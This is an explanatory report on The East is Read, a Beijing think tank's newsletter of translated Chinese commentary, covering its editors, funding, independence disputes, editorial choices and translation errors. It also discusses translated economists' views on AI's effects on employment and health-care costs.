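# The East is Read: an English newsletter of translated Chinese policy commentary

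## Who publishes The East is Read, and who reads it

The East is Read is a free English-language newsletter on Substack, a platform for publishing posts by email and on the web. Its editors choose Chinese articles, speeches and policy documents, translate them, and explain who wrote them and where they first appeared. The editors work at the Center for China and Globalization (CCG), a Beijing think tank that hosts the newsletter and, according to the newsletter's About page, "takes no position on issues raised in the newsletter". Zichen Wang is the editor and Yuxuan Jia is the associate editor, though people often call the newsletter Yuxuan Jia's Substack because Jia signs so many of the translations.

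The name is a pun on "The East Is Red", a song praising Mao Zedong that was China's unofficial anthem during the Cultural Revolution.

A typical issue contains an English translation of one Chinese text, complete or nearly so, with some context. A translation that Jia signed on 2 August 2026, published in Wang's sister newsletter Pekingnology, follows the usual format. It opens with the editor's introduction, which here is six short paragraphs in English. From these, the reader learns that the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, had met three days earlier and asked for faster public spending, that economists disagree about how much good more investment would do, and that the author, Xu Gao, is chief economist of Bank of China International. The introduction also identifies the source text (the Chinese original), which is a chapter in a May 2026 book. Xu had posted the chapter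 on 31 May on his WeChat blog, a public account on the Chinese app WeChat, where many Chinese scholars and institutions publish. After the introduction comes the Chinese headline, linked to the original so that readers of Chinese can check the wording, and then the translation.

The East is Read mainly covers foreign policy and economics, and most of its posts have nothing to do with AI. In mid-September 2025, none of the twelve posts on its front page was about AI. Those posts spanned eighteen days, so subscribers get about two every three days.

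### The editors and their helpers

Wang spent more than eleven years at Xinhua, China's state news agency, including 29 months in Brussels covering the European Union. He started Pekingnology as a personal project in May 2020, while at Xinhua, and stresses that he did so "within China's state apparatus without official approval". In October 2022 he left Xinhua for CCG and took Pekingnology with him. He was on leave from July 2024 to July 2025 to study for a master's degree in public policy at Princeton, and he has been CCG's Deputy Secretary-General since December 2025.

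That last promotion affects how to read the "no position" disclaimer, because the editor is now part of the management of the institute that disclaims his newsletter's contents. His career also doesn't place him clearly in one camp. *A New Generation of Chinese Intellectuals*, a podcast page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that he won internal awards from Xinhua and the Chinese authorities, and that the US State Department invited him to America in autumn 2023 on its visitor programme.

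Jia joined CCG straight from Beijing Foreign Studies University and has been associate editor since July 2023. Another version of the About text, which survives in Newsletterly's directory entry *Zichen Wang and Yuxuan Jia*, credits both with jointly running all three of CCG's newsletters. Nothing suggests that either had left by late 2026. At the end of October, Wang still described himself as editor of all three, with Jia in "an instrumental role", and Reletter's November directory entry, *Pekingnology*, lists both at CCG.

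Younger people do much of the translating. Seven of The East is Read's own nine posts on that September 2025 front page named another co-translator alongside Wang or Jia. Reletter's *The East is Read*, a listing from about December 2024, has short biographies of four such contributors, all university students interning at CCG. Two came from China Foreign Affairs University, where one studied diplomacy and the other international security. A third studied English literature at Beijing Foreign Studies University, and the fourth was a master's student at Tsinghua. This background is good preparation for translating a speech on the world order, but less obviously so for a text on chip design or model training. A reader relying on a technical term in such a translation would do well to check the linked Chinese original.

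### Three newsletters, one office

CCG runs two other Substack newsletters with the same staff. One of them, CCG Update, is the institute's own bulletin. Reletter's *CCG Update* records that in November 2026 the newsletter sent out invitations to book launches, transcripts of CCG events and a round-up of the CCG president's media appearances.

Pekingnology is harder to tell apart from The East is Read. It began as Wang's own publication, and he still writes first-person commentary for it, such as a November 2026 report on a Hong Kong University forum in Beijing about trust in science. But it also publishes translations of Chinese economists, often signed by Jia, that would fit in either newsletter.

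The two newsletters also share posts. Substack lets the owner of one newsletter cross-post, or send a post to the readers of another, and three of the twelve items on the September 2025 front page were marked as published on Pekingnology. Posts seem to go the other way as well. The Xu Gao translation of August 2026 appeared in Pekingnology's feed, but some of its images link to an address at eastisread.com, which suggests that Jia put the post together at The East is Read and then cross-posted or copied it. Because the same translation can appear under two names, someone counting how often "Chinese newsletters" have aired an argument could count one post twice. Someone citing a translation should give the address where they read it, along with the source text.

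CCG may take no position on what The East is Read publishes, but there is also some overlap between the newsletter and the institute. On 12 September 2025 the newsletter carried an article by CCG's president, who argued that the China-led Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security and economic bloc, can help where the United Nations is paralysed.

### What CCG is

Henry Huiyao Wang and Mabel Lu Miao founded CCG in 2008 and still lead it, he as president and she as secretary-general. Henry Wang, who is not the Wang who edits the newsletter, has advised several government bodies, including the State Council, China's cabinet. In a 2025 interview with The Wire China, a magazine on Chinese business and politics, he said CCG holds about 100 events a year, has published more than 100 books, and aims its work at policymakers both in China and abroad.

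CCG calls itself non-governmental, and by the usual formal tests it is. It hires its own staff, and the Chinese government has no budget line for it. The UN's Economic and Social Council has given it consultative status as a non-governmental organisation. *Whispering advice, roaring praises*, a paper from the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Germany, counts more than 1,900 think tanks active in China. MERICS classes CCG as private and without official affiliation. Beijing's civil affairs department, a government office, rates it a "4A" non-governmental organisation.

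A non-governmental institute has less independence in Beijing than it would in Brussels, and Henry Wang acknowledged this to The Wire China. "Any organization in China is governed by the party in power," he said, adding that non-governmental does not mean anti-government. He also maintained that CCG's events and books are entirely uncensored. That is hard to reconcile with what happened in 2021, when scholars at a CCG event criticised China's propaganda abroad. CCG and the speakers were attacked online, and posts about the event began to disappear from the Chinese internet. Still, CCG would not have held the event if it only repeated the official line.

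### The dispute over its independence

The doubts about CCG centre on the United Front Work Department, the Communist Party bureau that works to build support for the party and isolate its critics among people outside it, in China and abroad. Axios set out the case in *Semafor's China problem* (2023), when the American news startup Semafor took on CCG as a partner for a business forum. According to Axios, CCG was founded under the auspices of the Western Returned Scholars Association, a body for Chinese people who have studied abroad, and the department directs that association. Henry Wang had been an adviser to the department. He mentioned this in his Chinese biography but not his English one, and deleted it from the Chinese one after *Foreign Policy* magazine reported it in 2018. That year he also withdrew from a panel in Washington on the department's influence work.

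CCG rejected this. A spokesperson told Axios that two individuals had founded the institute and that the association "did not and do not lead, oversee, or regulate CCG", nor finance it. Axios then cited an October 2015 statement from CCG's website that named a committee of the association as one of CCG's initiators. The spokesperson replied that staff had described the founding "incorrectly". They had been trying to keep a private think tank alive in a difficult institutional environment, the spokesperson said, and had pointed to the most plausible link to a long-established organisation.

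Two years later Henry Wang gave The Wire China a somewhat different account of his own part. He first called the association with the United Front unsubstantiated. When the interviewer brought up an archived page of his website, he agreed that he had sat on an expert advisory committee for the department, for "three, four years", to advise on helping returned students. He saw nothing wrong in it. He said that he no longer holds any post in the association or advises any United Front body, and that he is not a member of the Communist Party. (He does sit on the central committee of the Jiusan Society, one of the eight minor parties that China permits under Communist Party leadership.)

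The advisory role is no longer in dispute, but the question of who founded CCG remains. The institute's explanation conflicts with its own earlier words and at least one outside record. *Western Returned Scholars Association delegation visits USCI*, a notice from the University of Southern California's U.S.-China Institute about a visit by the association's policy committee, states that the association "has created a think tank", CCG. The notice may only repeat what the visitors told their hosts. If CCG's version is right, though, a private institute in Beijing found it prudent to claim a party-supervised parent that it did not have, which shows a good deal about the conditions under which it works.

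It is unclear how much any of this affects the newsletter. Axios and The Wire China were looking into CCG and its president, and neither reported that a party body had picked, blocked or altered a translation. An effect on which texts the editors choose is more likely. Their employer depends on official goodwill, so they have reason to pass over certain texts, and nobody outside the office can see which ones.

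### Who pays

The newsletter has no paid tier and no subscription income. Media Bias Fact Check, an American site that rates news outlets, previously reported that it sold subscriptions, but corrects this in its entry *East is Read* (last updated in August 2026). Wang and Jia are full-time, salaried CCG employees. Wang also states that he registered the Substack account personally and that CCG sets aside no budget for the newsletter.

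Although The East is Read has no budget, CCG funds it by paying for the translators' time, which is most of what a translation newsletter costs. The account is registered to Wang personally, so he, and not the institute, would presumably keep control of it if he ever left CCG. He has a comparable arrangement for Pekingnology, which he brought to CCG under an agreement that he would remain its editor. The About page invites readers to get in touch for "bespoke advice and research", which may be a way for the editors to earn some money from them.

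CCG's own money comes from donations and grants from companies and individuals, and from selling services such as research, training and events. Wang describes the customers as "public and private sectors", so CCG may have government clients even though it has no government budget line. Henry Wang mentions businessmen and multinational sponsors. Media Bias Fact Check names one backer, the Dongwoo Globalization Think Tank Foundation, and notes that CCG publishes no full list of donors. Outsiders therefore cannot check how much of CCG's income comes from any one source.

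### Who reads it

The best available subscriber figure for The East is Read is 11,000. It comes from *Zichen Wang*, an undated biography on the website of the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), an American think tank. The biography describes Wang as still studying at Princeton, which dates it to between July 2024 and July 2025, and lists nearly 20,000 subscribers for Pekingnology. An earlier biography at CSIS, written sometime after autumn 2023, lists 10,000 for The East is Read and nearly 12,000 for Pekingnology. If both are right, Pekingnology's subscriber count grew by about two-thirds between the two biographies, while The East is Read's grew by a tenth.

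These are round numbers from speaker biographies, probably supplied by Wang, and are at least sixteen months old. The directory Reletter shows its subscriber estimates only to paying customers. The two newsletters' subscriber counts shouldn't be added together, because many people must subscribe to both. A free subscription also shows only that someone once entered an email address. The newsletter's own posts in the September 2025 list had drawn only 4 to 14 likes each, although people who read by email seldom click on anything.

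Wang claims that Pekingnology has more subscribers than any other English-language newsletter produced in mainland China. *Zichen Wang*, a biography published by the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, calls both Pekingnology and The East is Read "most-subscribed" among newsletters from within China. No independent count supports either claim, but both are plausible because there are few such newsletters.

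Most of the evidence about who reads The East is Read concerns its sister publication, Pekingnology. The outlets that Wang names as having quoted his work, including *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, Bloomberg and *The Guardian*, quoted Pekingnology. The China-Britain Business Council, a trade body, put Pekingnology second in a list of ten essential China newsletters. The U.S.-China Business Council described the two newsletters together as influential in March 2026. Wang also keeps a public spreadsheet, built with ChatGPT's help, of citations and republications of both newsletters and their editors since 2021. Because the spreadsheet combines the two newsletters and the editors' own appearances, its length doesn't measure how often others have cited translations from The East is Read. The newsletters listed on The East is Read's home page are ones its editors recommend, so they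 don't show who reads it.

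## How texts are chosen, translated and framed

Each post in The East is Read contains words by several people, so anyone quoting one has to work out whose words they are. For example, *PhD dropout's exposé forces an academic fraud reckoning in China* (Yuan and Jia, 2026), dated 29 May, contains their translation of a commentary by Wang Mingyuan, a researcher at the Beijing Reform and Development Research Association. Wang argues that Chinese universities reward academics for publishing many papers, and that original work suffers as a result.

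### One post, part by part

The editors wrote the headline and subheading for Wang Mingyuan's commentary. The headline is about a former doctoral student whose videos accused well-known scholars of faking data, though Wang gives him only one paragraph. The subheading is closer to the commentary because it sums up the case against China's system for evaluating academics.

The byline names the translators, Qingqu Yuan and Yuxuan Jia, so anyone who cites the post by its byline alone will credit them with Wang Mingyuan's opinions. Yuan is a guest contributor whose profile lists Oxford and Peking University.

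A block quotation follows, with Zichen Wang's name under it, about the unhurried time and open society that originality needs. The words are Wang Mingyuan's, copied from near the end of the translation. Zichen Wang, the editor, was presumably recommending the passage, but the layout makes it look as if he wrote it. In other posts, the words in this position are his own. When *one billion people in China have never been on a plane* (Li and Jia, 2026) returned to an economist's estimate from 2019, he used the space to add new figures from the aviation regulator and to say that the estimate was probably not far off.

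The editor's introduction, signed by Jia, is nine paragraphs long and contains nearly all the news in the post. The blogger, known as "Geng Tongxue Tells Stories", left his doctoral programme at Beihang University in 2025. In April and May 2026 he questioned papers involving five prominent scholars at four universities. Tongji University in Shanghai removed a dean after finding misconduct in a *Nature* paper he had challenged, and the three other universities opened investigations. Jia, not Wang Mingyuan, reports all this and also explains the "talent hats", national titles that academics win largely through papers and grants and that bring them bigger laboratories, more money and often less scrutiny.

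Jia introduces the author and the source text, which appeared on 21 May on a WeChat blog called Fuchengmen No. 6 Courtyard, only towards the end. She calls the text an "influential" expression of a wider concern, but gives no readership figure and names no one it influenced, so readers can't check that judgement from the post.

Some introductions give more detail about the source. For *theorising AI's impact on China's employment future*, by the leading labour economist Cai (2026), the editors named the book it draws on, the WeChat blog that published it and the date, and added that Cai had authorised the translation.

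The Chinese title, 中国学术的泡沫化、绩效网格化和板结化, follows the introduction. It literally means something like "how Chinese academia is turning into a bubble, being divided up by performance targets and hardening". The last term, 板结化, describes soil becoming compacted. The English title uses "Stifling" instead, but the translation keeps the soil image. The Chinese title mentions neither fraud nor the blogger.

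A reader commenting on The East is Read's site objected that faking research and publishing research of little value are different problems. The post's headline and introduction are mostly about fakery, while the commentary is mostly about low-value research. Wang Mingyuan is partly responsible for the confusion, because he treats the blogger's accusations as evidence for his own complaint about overproduction.

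Notes in square brackets in the translation are the editors', such as one explaining that Qian Sanqiang was the father of China's nuclear programme. But not every addition seems to be bracketed. The explanation that "white expert" was a label for technically competent but politically unreliable intellectuals may well be the translators', since many Chinese readers would already know this. The opening paragraph is repeated word for word much further down, and only the original would show whether Wang Mingyuan or the editors put it at the top.

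The post ends with a link to another translation of Wang Mingyuan, on meritocracy. The link goes to Inside China, a different newsletter by Fred Gao, so a reader following such links may leave The East is Read without noticing.

### Two numbers that look wrong

Wang Mingyuan counts China's papers in journals covered by the Science Citation Index, an academic database. In the English translation, the number "nearly tripled" between 2015 and 2024, but it nearly quadrupled, from 229,700 to 867,000. The increase, about 640,000, is nearly three times the 2015 figure. Chinese writers often describe growth by the size of the increase, so the error may be in the translation rather than the original.

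The other problem is more serious because it changes which country is ahead in the Nature Index, a ranking of countries and institutions by their papers in selected journals. In the English text, China's score has "exceeded 60 per cent of the U.S. level", which puts China well behind, but a caption earlier in the post puts China's share above America's. A likely explanation is that the Chinese for "exceeds 60 per cent of America's" can differ by a single character from "exceeds America's by 60 per cent", which would fit the caption.

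It is impossible to tell whether a person or a machine made these slips. Wang writes on Pekingnology's About page that AI, especially ChatGPT, often drafts translations there, and people then review and correct them. The East is Read's About page has no such statement, but the same editors run both newsletters and probably work in a similar way. The English in the fraud post is fluent throughout, which makes such errors easy to miss, so numbers need checking against the Chinese as much as technical terms do.

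### What the editors chose in 2025

The East is Read's *Sitemap* for 2025 lists 128 titles, or about one every three days. (The front page from September 2025 caught the newsletter at roughly twice its usual pace.) Sorted by title alone, they fall into these groups:

| Subject | Posts in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Economy, business and finance | 46 |
| Foreign policy | 28 |
| Society, health, law and history | 28 |
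| Opinion pieces by Henry Huiyao Wang, CCG's president | 13 |
| Taiwan and maritime disputes | 10 |
| AI or an AI company | 2 |
| Event notice | 1 |

Some of these classifications are judgement calls. A post about migrant workers, for instance, could count as economy or society. Most of Henry Wang's pieces are about foreign affairs, so if they and the Taiwan and maritime posts were counted as foreign policy, that group would be about as large as the economy group.

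Of the two titles on AI, one is by Gordon Liu on whether AI can reduce the price of health care, and the other is by Lu Ming on what local governments can learn from DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company. Six posts were about stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency.

Titles understate the coverage of AI, since an article on growth or jobs can discuss it at length without naming it in the headline. At least four other titles from 2025 suggest a connection to AI: one on algorithms and political polarisation, one on the digital monitoring of couriers, one on health care and surgical robots, and a transcript on geopolitics, technology and finance. Even if all four were mainly about AI, the total would be six, about one post in twenty. The list also includes cross-posts from Pekingnology, so it shows what subscribers received rather than what The East is Read's own staff produced.

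The count covers only 2025, and the balance may have shifted since. The East is Read ran Cai Fang's article on AI and employment in 2026, but other AI material went to its sister newsletter, Wang's Pekingnology, so anyone following the subject needs both. For example, Pekingnology's *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China* (2026) covers an article of his from the front page of *Study Times* in June. Of the twelve posts on Pekingnology's front page in early November 2026, two were mainly about AI, one by Wang himself on the marketing of Kimi, a Chinese AI model, and one by Henry Wang on AI talks between the US and China. Two more mentioned AI in their subheadings.

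A few authors appear repeatedly. In 2025 Yan Xuetong, an international relations scholar at Tsinghua University, had five posts. Five others had three each: the economists Huang Yiping and Yao Yang, the health economist Gordon Liu, the political scientist Shiping Tang, and Hu Bo, who writes on maritime affairs. Hu directs the South China Sea Probing Initiative, a Beijing research group, and The East is Read also published the group's satellite images of Vietnamese construction in the Spratly Islands. At least four of the six maritime posts therefore came from Hu or his group, so the newsletter's coverage of that subject largely reflects one institution's view.

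### "No position"

CCG's president had more than twice as many posts in 2025 as any other author. His thirteen opinion pieces make up a tenth of the list. Two transcripts, one of his conversation with a former Danish foreign minister and one of the historian Adam Tooze speaking at CCG, bring the total connected with the institute to fifteen. Some of the titles are plainly favourable to Beijing, such as "Unlike the US, China is not trying to shut out the future".

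The East is Read's disclaimer that CCG "takes no position" can still be true in the narrow sense that CCG doesn't endorse what others write. But subscribers hear from CCG's president far more often than from anyone else, and his pieces are best read as the views of the editors' employer rather than as a sample of Chinese opinion.

Other posts are more critical of the Chinese state than the disclaimer suggests. In 2025 the editors ran a geographer's argument that China had massively overbuilt high-speed rail, research on how government control holds back crop breeding, and Zhao Hong's views on state overreach. Jia and Jiang (2026) went further in *Reading China through its most courageous reporting*, translating the winners' list of the Journalists Home News Prize, which Chinese journalists created outside the state honours system. Liu Hu, a veteran investigative reporter, had announced the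 winners on his WeChat blog with a citation for each. Jia and Jiang added excerpts from the articles, so they also chose which parts of each article to show.

Some of the newsletter's choices suggest that it does not exist only to improve China's image. One of the prize-winning articles is about hospitals that refuse to admit dying children under five, because the authorities judge districts by their under-five mortality rate. Another returns to Wuhan five years after the first Covid outbreak. It describes an online protest after the death of Li Wenliang, the doctor whom police had reprimanded for warning former classmates about the disease. Participants photographed themselves in masks bearing slogans such as "freedom of speech".

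Still, much of the criticism comes from people who have had official careers, and it concerns policy. The East is Read's *Wang Xiaolu’s alternative tally of who gets China’s national income* presents the economist's estimate that the state's real share of the country's resources has more than doubled since 1998, from 19 per cent to 41. Wang was once on the council of a society under China's economic planning agency. In *Former Chinese senior economic official urges broader opening of services sector*, Yin Yanlin, a former deputy director of the Communist Party's top economic policy body, calls for more foreign access to telecoms, education, health care and finance. None of the 128 titles from 2025 challenges Communist Party rule or criticises Xi Jinping.

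### A rating and its reversal

Media Bias Fact Check first reviewed the newsletter in December 2025 and concluded that its selection favoured the Chinese establishment. On 7 August 2026 the site withdrew that judgement, writing that it had "overstated the extent" of the problem. It now rates The East is Read "Least Biased", with "High" factual reporting. Its reviewer cites the posts on academic fraud, the journalism prize, Wang Xiaolu and Yin Yanlin, and notes that articles favourable to China are generally clearly attributed to their authors. The site still deducts some marks because most of the newsletter's sources publish on the mainland, where the state restricts the media.

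The new verdict is closer to the evidence, but the method behind it is weak. The reviewer lists four examples but does not say how many posts are critical. All four date from 2026, after the first review, although the 2025 list already contained critical titles. The reviewer also praises the accuracy of the translations without describing any comparison with the Chinese originals. One of the examples, the fraud post, contains the two doubtful numbers.

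The site's left–right scale also suits Chinese media poorly. Huitsing (2021), writing for the same site, rated China Digital Times "Right-Center" because of its one-sided opposition to the Chinese government, but opposing a Communist government doesn't make a publication conservative. A "Least Biased" rating is therefore little help in deciding whether a translated economist is representative. The most useful finding in the August review is separate from the rating. It is that the newsletter's strongest bias is towards debates within China's academic and policy establishment. Three weeks later, Media Bias Fact Check also rated Pekingnology "Least Biased" and credited it with disclosing its use of AI.

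### What censorship removes

The editors take most of their source texts from mainland Chinese publications. Authors there know that a publisher may refuse an article or a platform may delete it, and many leave out whatever seems too risky. Readers of the translation can't see these omissions, which happen before the editors choose a text.

A deleted text can still appear in the newsletter if someone has saved a copy and the editors are willing to use it. One of the prize finalists that Jia and Jiang translated is an investigation of a domestic killing in Mengcun, Hebei province. Phoenix News published it in September 2025, and people on WeChat read it more than 140,000 times within a week. It was later deleted. Liu's citation attributes the deletion to the subject's sensitivity, while Jia and Jiang note in brackets only that the publisher removed the original. They could translate an excerpt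 because copies survived elsewhere.

Criticism is also easier to publish once part of the state has shown that it accepts the subject. Before the fraud post appeared, Xinhua had interviewed the blogger in a way that seemed to support him, and People's Daily Online had discussed weak oversight in universities. The prize's top nonfiction award went to a report on a rape case that the Supreme People's Court had selected as one of the year's ten landmark cases. These facts don't make the reporting less valuable, but they suggest that a critical translation often shows what the authorities were letting people debate at the time. If the newsletter has nothing on a subject, perhaps nobody was writing about it, censors had removed what was written, or the editors weren't interested.

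### How other translators choose

Other newsletters and websites that translate mainland texts face the same restrictions, but their editors choose differently. Like The East is Read, Interpret: China, a translation library run by the Washington think tank CSIS, covers AI and employment. Its translation of Cai's *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?* opens with a summary and a list of key takeaways.

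Sinification, another newsletter, also concentrates on establishment scholars but gives more information about them. Its *China's AI Strategy* (Di, 2025) translates an article from a Renmin University journal on AI competition between the US and China, and profiles its author's research, education and time at foreign universities. Jia, by contrast, gives Wang Mingyuan's job in a single clause. Sinification has also begun to interview its authors. In *An Interview with Yao Yang* (Mardell, 2026), the economist admits that he is less confident than he was that China will avoid what happened to Japan in the 1990s. An interviewer can ask about something the author left out of a published article, though the author is still speaking on the record.

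The East is Read differs most from ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter on AI. *ChinAI Newsletter* lists its subjects as China's AI strategy, the companies and thinkers involved, and the ethics of AI development. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* includes a translated report from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. In July 2025 the institute published safety tests of fifteen models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and rated nine of them medium risk. ChinAI notes that most of the institute's results are anonymous, so readers can't tell which model did badly. The East is Read had no title in 2025 on the safety testing of AI models, AI chips or AI regulation.

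## Translations on AI, jobs and health care

The East is Read's posts on AI tend to come from economists, who write more about wages and prices than about the technology itself. One of the most senior is Cai Fang, who held vice-ministerial rank as a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research academy. He heads China's association of labour economists and sits on a World Bank advisory council on jobs. In February 2026 he adapted the introduction to his book *New Trends in China's Employment* into an article, which The East is Read translated.

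### Cai Fang's two phases

Cai divides AI's effect on employment into two phases. In the first, AI destroys jobs that need little human capital (education and skills) and creates jobs that need more. In his view, more skilled people, rather than machines, are replacing less skilled people. The number of new jobs therefore depends on how fast people can acquire the skills. Meanwhile, inequality grows as owners of capital gain relative to workers and skilled workers gain relative to unskilled ones.

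In the second phase, AI equals or surpasses human intelligence and, through software agents and robots, tends to replace all human jobs. Differences in skill between workers then stop mattering. Cai believes the first phase has arrived and early signs of the second are visible. He says the second phase depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. He says nearly all the relevant experts think AGI could come soon, but cites no survey.

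Cai doesn't expect the wealth from AI to trickle down by itself. He quotes the American investor Marc Andreessen, who argues that technology raises wages and frees people for more valuable work. Cai sees some merit in this but thinks the benefits reach everyone only if all groups can find work, productivity rises evenly across sectors and institutions share out the proceeds. Digital businesses often become more productive as they grow, so a few companies may take most of the market. He also describes workers moving from more productive sectors into less productive ones, the reverse of the usual pattern in a developing economy.

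Cai uses the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index to show where China is weak. China ranks 31st overall, well above its position for income per person. It ranks 14th in digital infrastructure and 29th in innovation and economic integration, but only 37th in human capital and labour market policies and 41st in regulation and ethics. The low ranks fit his argument that China's institutions lag behind its technology. The index measures how ready a country is for AI, so it can't show how many jobs AI will destroy. Cai doesn't say which year the ranks are from.

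His proposals cover five areas: regulation to steer AI towards good uses, stronger labour market institutions and social protection, the use of AI in employment policy, new kinds of education and training, and fairer sharing of productivity gains. For example, he would make preschool and upper secondary school compulsory, and preserve trades such as bookshops for their cultural and nostalgic as well as economic value.

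Cai maintains that education and social protection remain the main remedies in both phases. But if the second phase cuts the link between people's skills and their earnings, as he expects, more training can't restore it, and social protection has to be nearly the whole remedy. He seems partly aware of this, because he also proposes using welfare and redistribution to separate workers' pay from their individual productivity.

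### From the book to the Party School

Four months later, Cai made a milder case to a more official audience. *Study Times*, a newspaper of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, ran his article on its front page on 19 June 2026, and Pekingnology translated it. The article omits the phase in which AI tends to replace all human jobs. Cai still expects AI to move from average skills to the highest expertise, and then, with robots, to much manual work. But he now calls this "in essence" a structural imbalance, in which old skills lose value while new ones gain it. He adds that AI could in theory create as many jobs as it destroys. He may have changed his mind, adapted to his readers or had less space.

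The newspaper article is more concrete about welfare than the book's introduction. Cai suggests gradually moving the minimum wage towards a living wage, which covers a worker's basic needs. He would turn the pension scheme for urban and rural residents into a basic pension that all older people receive equally and unconditionally, even if they never paid in. He also wants to expand China's minimum living allowance, borrowing from the idea of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. He gives no costs for these proposals.

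He gives a good reason for making benefits more universal, and it holds even if AGI never arrives. Targeted benefits require officials to know who needs help, but nobody can say which degree or skills will protect someone from AI. The case for strict eligibility tests weakens as it gets harder to predict who will lose their job.

Cai argues for government intervention because a company that replaces workers with AI profits immediately, while the benefits of creating jobs often come later and go to society as a whole. He wants the state to pay some of those benefits in advance to companies that develop AI for creating jobs. He doesn't explain how officials would recognise such technology, which is difficult because the same software can help one worker and make another redundant.

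Government policy has since moved somewhat in his direction, although nothing shows that he caused it. In *China's AI Jobs Problem*, written for the newsletter Sinification, Farquharson (2026) reported that the State Council told local governments on 23 October to "exercise prudence" about how fast they deploy AI in labour-intensive industries. Farquharson thinks no body this authoritative had called so unequivocally for slower adoption before, but notes that the government still strongly favours spreading AI through the economy. He also sees practical and fiscal obstacles to the government's employment strategy.

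### Two meanings of "alignment"

Cai calls for AI to be in "alignment" with employment goals. He defines alignment as guiding technology through laws, social norms and public intentions, and says China should align AI with "an employment-friendly model of development". AI researchers usually use the word differently, to mean making a model pursue the aims its developers or users intend instead of other aims it may have picked up in training.

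If a company tells an AI system to take over its call centre and the system does exactly that, honestly and safely, it is aligned in the technical sense. It still fails Cai's test if the staff lose their jobs and nothing replaces those jobs. A system that created thousands of jobs while deceiving its users might pass his test but would fail the technical one.

Cai's methods also differ from those of researchers, who try to align a model by changing how they train it and testing how it behaves. He relies mainly on regulation, industrial policy, incentives and penalties. In the book's introduction he comes closer to the technical work when he proposes building employment-first principles into algorithms and the choice of data, but he doesn't explain how a model would weigh a user's request against jobs elsewhere in the economy. In the article that Interpret: China translated, Cai does mention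 human "control" of AI, and he treats it and strong welfare systems as conditions for not panicking. Readers who search the newsletters for "alignment" will still find a labour economist's views on jobs, which are poor evidence of what Chinese researchers think about controlling AI models.

### Dandan Zhang and the hiring data

Dandan Zhang, vice dean of Peking University's National School of Development, has more data on what AI is already doing to jobs. *Dandan Zhang on AI and Jobs: Neither Pause nor Panic* is listed below Pekingnology's translation of Cai's article. The list also includes a post from The East is Read, so it doesn't show which newsletter published Zhang's. According to the post's opening lines, AI is affecting work more broadly and quickly than earlier technologies did, but its most dramatic effects on employment are still mostly potential.

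Zhang was more specific in June 2026, saying that employers were cutting back on new entry-level positions rather than laying off existing workers en masse, according to Caixin's *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026). Cai also thinks that young people with only entry-level skills are among the first to suffer, but is more worried about what comes next and warns that the damage could become visible suddenly.

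In an early study, summarised by Peking University's National School of Development, Zhang's team sampled more than a million records from a leading recruitment site, dating from January 2018 to April 2023. White-collar work such as finance, accounting and customer service looked most vulnerable to ChatGPT. The school and the recruitment platform Zhaopin later scored occupations by how exposed their work activities are to language models. *Large language models affecting jobs* (Li, 2025) gives 2024 scores of 0.89 for editing and translation and 0.68 for a group that includes human resources, finance and law. Recruitment fell in the most affected occupations between 2022 and 2024.

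Applicants are mismatched when their education or occupation doesn't fit the job. Zhang and Li (2025), in *How is AI reshaping the employment market?*, found that educational mismatch was getting worse across the Chinese labour market but easing in occupations highly exposed to AI. (This Li is Li Qiang, a vice president of Zhaopin.) According to an AI-generated summary in Caixin's *How AI Is Easing China's Worker-Job Mismatch* (2025), 40 to 45 per cent of applications are mismatched, and the improvement comes from clearer job signals and higher barriers to entry. Higher barriers hurt new graduates. If employers demand more and unsuitable candidates stop applying, the remaining applications fit better, but fewer people have a chance of getting in.

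These data are better evidence than predictions about AGI, but they can't fully support Zhang's contrast between hiring and layoffs. Job adverts and applications record attempts to hire and be hired, so dismissed workers don't appear in them until they look for another job. Some Chinese workers do report losing jobs in connection with AI. Chan and Fu (2026), in *Workers in China worry over being replaced*, describe a Beijing programmer whose boss asked whether AI could soon replace human coders. Two weeks later, the company laid him off with about 160 colleagues. Such cases don't show how common AI-related layoffs are. A fall in recruitment could also have causes other than AI, such as a weak economy.

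Later Zhaopin figures suggest that exposure to AI doesn't always lead to lasting decline. Global Neighbours' *How AI Is Rewiring White-Collar Work in China* reports that in the first quarter of 2026, demand was down 29 per cent from a year earlier for editors and 23 per cent for customer service staff, but up 73 per cent for people with language-model skills. Recruitment of translators had fallen sharply in 2024 but had begun to recover, and Li Qiang attributes the recovery to changed job requirements. The exposure index puts editing and translation in a single category, so it couldn't have predicted that demand for the two would diverge.

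### Baumol's cost disease

One of Cai's ideas for protecting employment is to subsidise more "Baumol-type" jobs, named after William Baumol, an American economist who explained in the 1960s why services that depend on people's time keep getting more expensive. *Can AI reduce the price of healthcare?* (Liu 2025) uses the same theory to explain rising medical costs. It is The East is Read's translation of a speech that Gordon Liu, a health economist at Peking University, gave on 16 August 2025.

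An example shows how the "cost disease" works. Suppose a factory worker and a nurse each earn 100 yuan an hour. The worker makes ten lamps an hour and the nurse sees two patients, so the labour cost is 10 yuan per lamp and 50 yuan per patient. Better machines then let the worker make twenty lamps an hour, and the factory doubles the wage to 200 yuan, so the labour cost per lamp is still 10 yuan. The hospital also has to pay 200 yuan, or its nurses would leave for better-paid work. But the nurse still sees two patients an hour, so the labour cost per patient rises to 100 yuan. If AI took over enough paperwork for the nurse to see four patients an hour, that cost would fall back to 50 yuan.

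Liu's American figures only partly fit Baumol's theory of the cost disease. Between 2000 and 2020, hourly wages rose by more than 80 per cent while televisions, phones and cars became cheaper, as Baumol would expect. In the simple version of the theory, the price of a service whose productivity never improves should rise about as fast as wages, but hospital prices rose by more than 200 per cent. Something besides the cost disease must also have pushed them up, and AI that saved nurses' time would not necessarily fix that other cause.

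Cai and Liu also want different things from these services. Cai hopes that low-productivity sectors will absorb workers whom AI displaces elsewhere, and Liu's figures give this hope some support. Employment in American physician, nursing and hospital services grew by 31 to 54 per cent between 1998 and 2018, compared with 17 per cent across all industries. But if AI cures the cost disease by letting fewer people do the same work, health care will need fewer workers unless cheaper care leads patients to use much more of it.

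### Could AI make health care cheaper?

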